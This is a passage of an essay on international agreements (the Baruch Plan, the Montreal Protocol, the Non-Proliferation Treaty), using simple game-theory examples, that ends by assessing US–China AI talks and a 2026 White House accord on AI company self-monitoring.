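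The federalists disagreed about what a world government should do. Most of the American movement wanted it to have only the powers it needed to prevent war. A committee at the University of Chicago wanted it to pursue justice as well, and its draft constitution of 1948 declared earth, water, air and energy the common property of the human race. The draft gave voters one delegate for every million people. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would have had about 6% of the delegates.

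The Soviet Union had even more reason to expect defeat in a world parliament. In 1947 four leading Soviet scientists wrote to Einstein that talk of world government was a cover for the expansion of American capitalism. Einstein had suggested that if the Soviet Union refused to join, other countries should start without it and let it join later. Such a federation would have looked to the Soviet government much like a hostile alliance.

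American support for world government declined as the Cold War deepened. After the Korean War began in 1950, it became hard to argue for sharing an army with the enemy, and anti-communists treated supporting world government as disloyal. Several state legislatures withdrew their earlier resolutions. The movement also lacked money, and few people came forward to replace its founders.

The support may always have been shallower than the poll suggested. The question didn't mention how many votes each country would have, so an American could say yes while imagining a world government that shared American values. Until someone wrote a constitution, supporters didn't have to consider that other countries could outvote them.

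### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs. Its plan, which Bernard Baruch presented to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, would have had an international authority own or manage the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make material for a bomb. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a counter-proposal.

| | American plan | Soviet proposal |
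|---|---|---|
| Mines and plants | The authority owns or manages the dangerous ones | Each state keeps its own |
| Existing bombs | The United States disposes of its bombs after controls are working | All states destroy their bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Inspection | The authority's inspectors can enter any country | None at first; in 1947, periodic visits to plants and special investigations of suspected breaches |
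| Punishment | Swift and certain, with no veto | National courts and the Security Council, with the veto |

Baruch's plan drew on an earlier report by a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. That report relied on warning instead of punishment. The authority would spread its plants among many countries. If a government seized the plants on its territory, everyone would know at once, and the other countries would have perhaps a year to respond before that government had a bomb. Baruch added the penalties and the ban on vetoes. Acheson thought these additions were a mistake, because punishing a great power would require the members to go to war, whatever the treaty specified.

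Each government wanted the other to take the larger risk first. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to stop work on its bomb and show inspectors where its mines and factories were, while the United States still had bombs that could destroy them. If the plan had then collapsed, American scientists would still have known how to build more. Under the Soviet proposal, the United States would have had to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was secretly building some.

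Suppose a government would gain 10 from a working agreement but lose 20 if it moved first and the other cheated. It should move first only if it thinks the chance of cheating is below one in three (⅔ × 10 = ⅓ × 20). Neither the American nor the Soviet government trusted the other that much. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme and had spies inside the American one, and President Truman told Baruch not to throw away the gun until the rest of the world could no longer arm itself. This was a commitment problem of the kind Fearon described. Carrying out the agreement in cautious stages couldn't remove it, because each stage would still have changed who could hurt whom.

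The two sides also disagreed about whose preferences the authority would follow. The commission had 12 members, and the Soviet Union could rely only on Poland. When the commission endorsed the American plan at the end of 1946, ten members voted in favour and those two abstained. Without a veto, the Soviet Union could expect to lose most disputes over its own factories. It tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

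The authority Baruch proposed would, at least in principle, have come closer to a singleton than the United Nations ever has. In 1957, states instead created the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects plants but doesn't own them and refers serious breaches to the Security Council.

### How the Montreal Protocol worked

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol, signed in 1987, required its members to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s and to freeze their use of halons, which were used in fire extinguishers. The members later agreed to phase out both completely. Rich countries stopped almost all production of CFCs by 1996, and poorer ones had until 2010.

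The United States, the strongest country, had a reason to comply whatever others did. In 1988 its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would cost the country about $21 billion. By 2165, the cuts would bring it benefits worth about $1.4 trillion if it acted alone and $3.6 trillion if other countries joined in, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. These figures depend on assumptions about very distant decades, but even if the benefits were a tenth as large, acting alone would have been worthwhile. American companies also expected to sell the substitutes.

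Other countries might still have stayed out and gone on using cheap CFCs. To prevent this, members banned trade in the chemicals with non-members, and later stopped importing products that contained them, such as refrigerators. Suppose a country earns $50 million a year in profit from refrigerators and would have to spend $10 million a year to switch to other chemicals. If it sells more than a fifth of its refrigerators to members, the ban would cost it more than switching.

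Poorer countries objected that rich ones had caused nearly all the damage to the ozone layer. In 1990 the members of the Montreal Protocol set up a fund, paid for by rich countries, to cover the extra cost of switching from CFCs. Rich countries promised $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined, as both soon did. Seven rich and seven poorer countries run the fund, and a decision needs a majority in each group. This gives poorer countries more say than their wealth alone would, and rich countries accepted it because they needed poorer countries' cooperation. If China had made hundreds of millions of refrigerators with CFCs, it could have undone the rich countries' cuts.

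The protocol's members can also tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers. This takes a two-thirds vote, with majorities among both rich and poorer countries, and the result binds those who voted against it. Few treaties give a majority so much power over sovereign states. Every member of the United Nations has now joined, and together they have phased out about 99% of the chemicals covered by the original controls. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese authorities cracked down. Monitoring stations abroad could detect the cheating without anyone's permission because CFCs mix into the air.

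### A treaty that accepts inequality

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, divides its members into two classes. The five countries that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967, the same five that have vetoes in the Security Council, may keep their weapons. Every other member promises never to acquire such weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear materials. In return, it gets access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

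Nearly every country accepted these terms. For many, the main benefit was that their neighbours would stay unarmed. Suppose two neighbours are each deciding whether to arm. If only one arms, it gains 3 and the other loses 5. If both arm, each loses 2. If neither arms, neither gains or loses anything. Each is better off arming whatever the other does, so both arm and lose 2. But if stronger powers impose a penalty worth 4 on any country that arms, each is better off staying unarmed whatever the other does.

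The United States and the Soviet Union provided such penalties, as well as protection. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which both depended on it for their defence, to abandon their weapons programmes. But nobody could impose a similar penalty on the United States or the Soviet Union. The treaty therefore bound weaker states to a rule that suited the strongest, though many weaker states wanted the rule too, and Ireland had been among the first to propose it.

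Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty isn't the only reason the number stayed low, since bombs are expensive and many countries never wanted them. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. But South Africa dismantled its six bombs and joined in 1991.

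The five have done much less to keep their side of the bargain. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000, but none of the five is close to disarming. When the American, Chinese and Russian leaders met together for the first time in November 2026, they agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

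### Why narrow agreements need no merger of values

Both treaties cover a few materials that inspectors or instruments can measure. The strongest members wanted the result for their own reasons and could put countries that stayed out at a disadvantage, while weaker members got something in return. Members are otherwise free to run their countries as they like, and they can withdraw after giving notice.

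Because of that freedom, members can want the same result for different reasons. Suppose that faction A has 60 units of resources and faction B has 40, and that a failing dam will soon cause a flood that destroys a tenth of everything. A would lose 6 units and B would lose 4. Repairing the dam takes only 2, so either faction would gain even if it made the repair alone. They may argue over how to split the 2 units, but they don't have to agree on whether to spend the rest on temples or telescopes. Similarly, a communist government and a capitalist one could both want fewer skin cancers.

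Control over a decisive weapon is different, because much of the weapon's value to a country is that its rivals lack it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty avoided this difficulty by letting the strongest countries keep their weapons. The Baruch Plan, which would have had the United States give up its atomic bombs once international controls were in place, ran into this difficulty and was never adopted.

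### Agreements on AI in 2026

Artificial intelligence presents both kinds of problem. A criminal gang that uses AI to attack hospitals threatens every government, but a lead in AI may also give one government power over the others. The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about the shared dangers while competing for the lead. In May 2026, China confirmed that they would hold a formal dialogue (South China Morning Post, *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*, 2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported in September that they had just held their first. Later that week, after a summit in Washington, both governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and another dialogue to be held in November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

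Before President Trump and President Xi met again in Shenzhen, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the meeting, he announced that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

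VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. China's foreign ministry spoke of keeping AI under human control but did not mention limits on military systems. The Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asked whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. It also recalled that Xi and President Biden made a narrower promise in November 2024, agreeing that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

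On 29 September, the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI). They promised to monitor their models, set up internal teams to check the monitoring, bring in outside auditors and have independent board committees oversee the results. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the president described this as self-policing. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord doesn't create a common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose who examines it and how.

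On 3 December, officials and the companies set the first deadlines. The companies agreed to have their internal teams and auditors in place by the end of the year and minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They would also "aim" to have board committees review their compliance by then, according to White House wording quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

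| Arrangement | What the parties promise | Who checks | Penalty for breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | To keep talking and to alert each other to serious incidents | The two governments | None announced |
| US–China military understanding, by the American account | To keep humans involved in major military operations | Nobody named | None announced |
| White House accord | Internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | Auditors each company hires | None in the accord |

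None of these arrangements is legally binding. A company that lied to customers or investors about its audits might face a lawsuit, but only under laws that already exist. According to the accord, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026)). Until that happens, the six companies are bound mainly by their reputations and by fear of stricter rules. No Chinese company signed, and neither did any government besides the United States.

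More countries took part in the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* explains that the General Assembly established the Dialogue by resolution. The Dialogue lets small states voice their views but has no power over the countries or companies that build the most advanced systems.

The United States and China disagree about global rules, and their views match their positions in the AI race. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation", while Xi had called in July for a "symphony of international cooperation" and more open-source AI (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). Sharing helps the country that is behind, much as the immediate destruction of all atomic bombs would have helped the Soviet Union in 1946.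 Bessent argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. Four days before he spoke, his government had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. These restrictions have legal force, but the United States imposed them unilaterally.

The day after his speech in Shenzhen, Trump said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details. The two presidents planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the military understanding. Monitoring would be harder than it was for CFCs, because no station abroad can detect whether an officer or a program chose a target.

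The incident channel requires much less, since a government can send a warning without giving up weapons or chips. The Acheson–Lilienthal report also relied on warnings, but they would have come from the authority's own staff. With the incident channel, the warning has to come from the government whose system has gone wrong, and that government might prefer to hide an accident that revealed how advanced its AI was.
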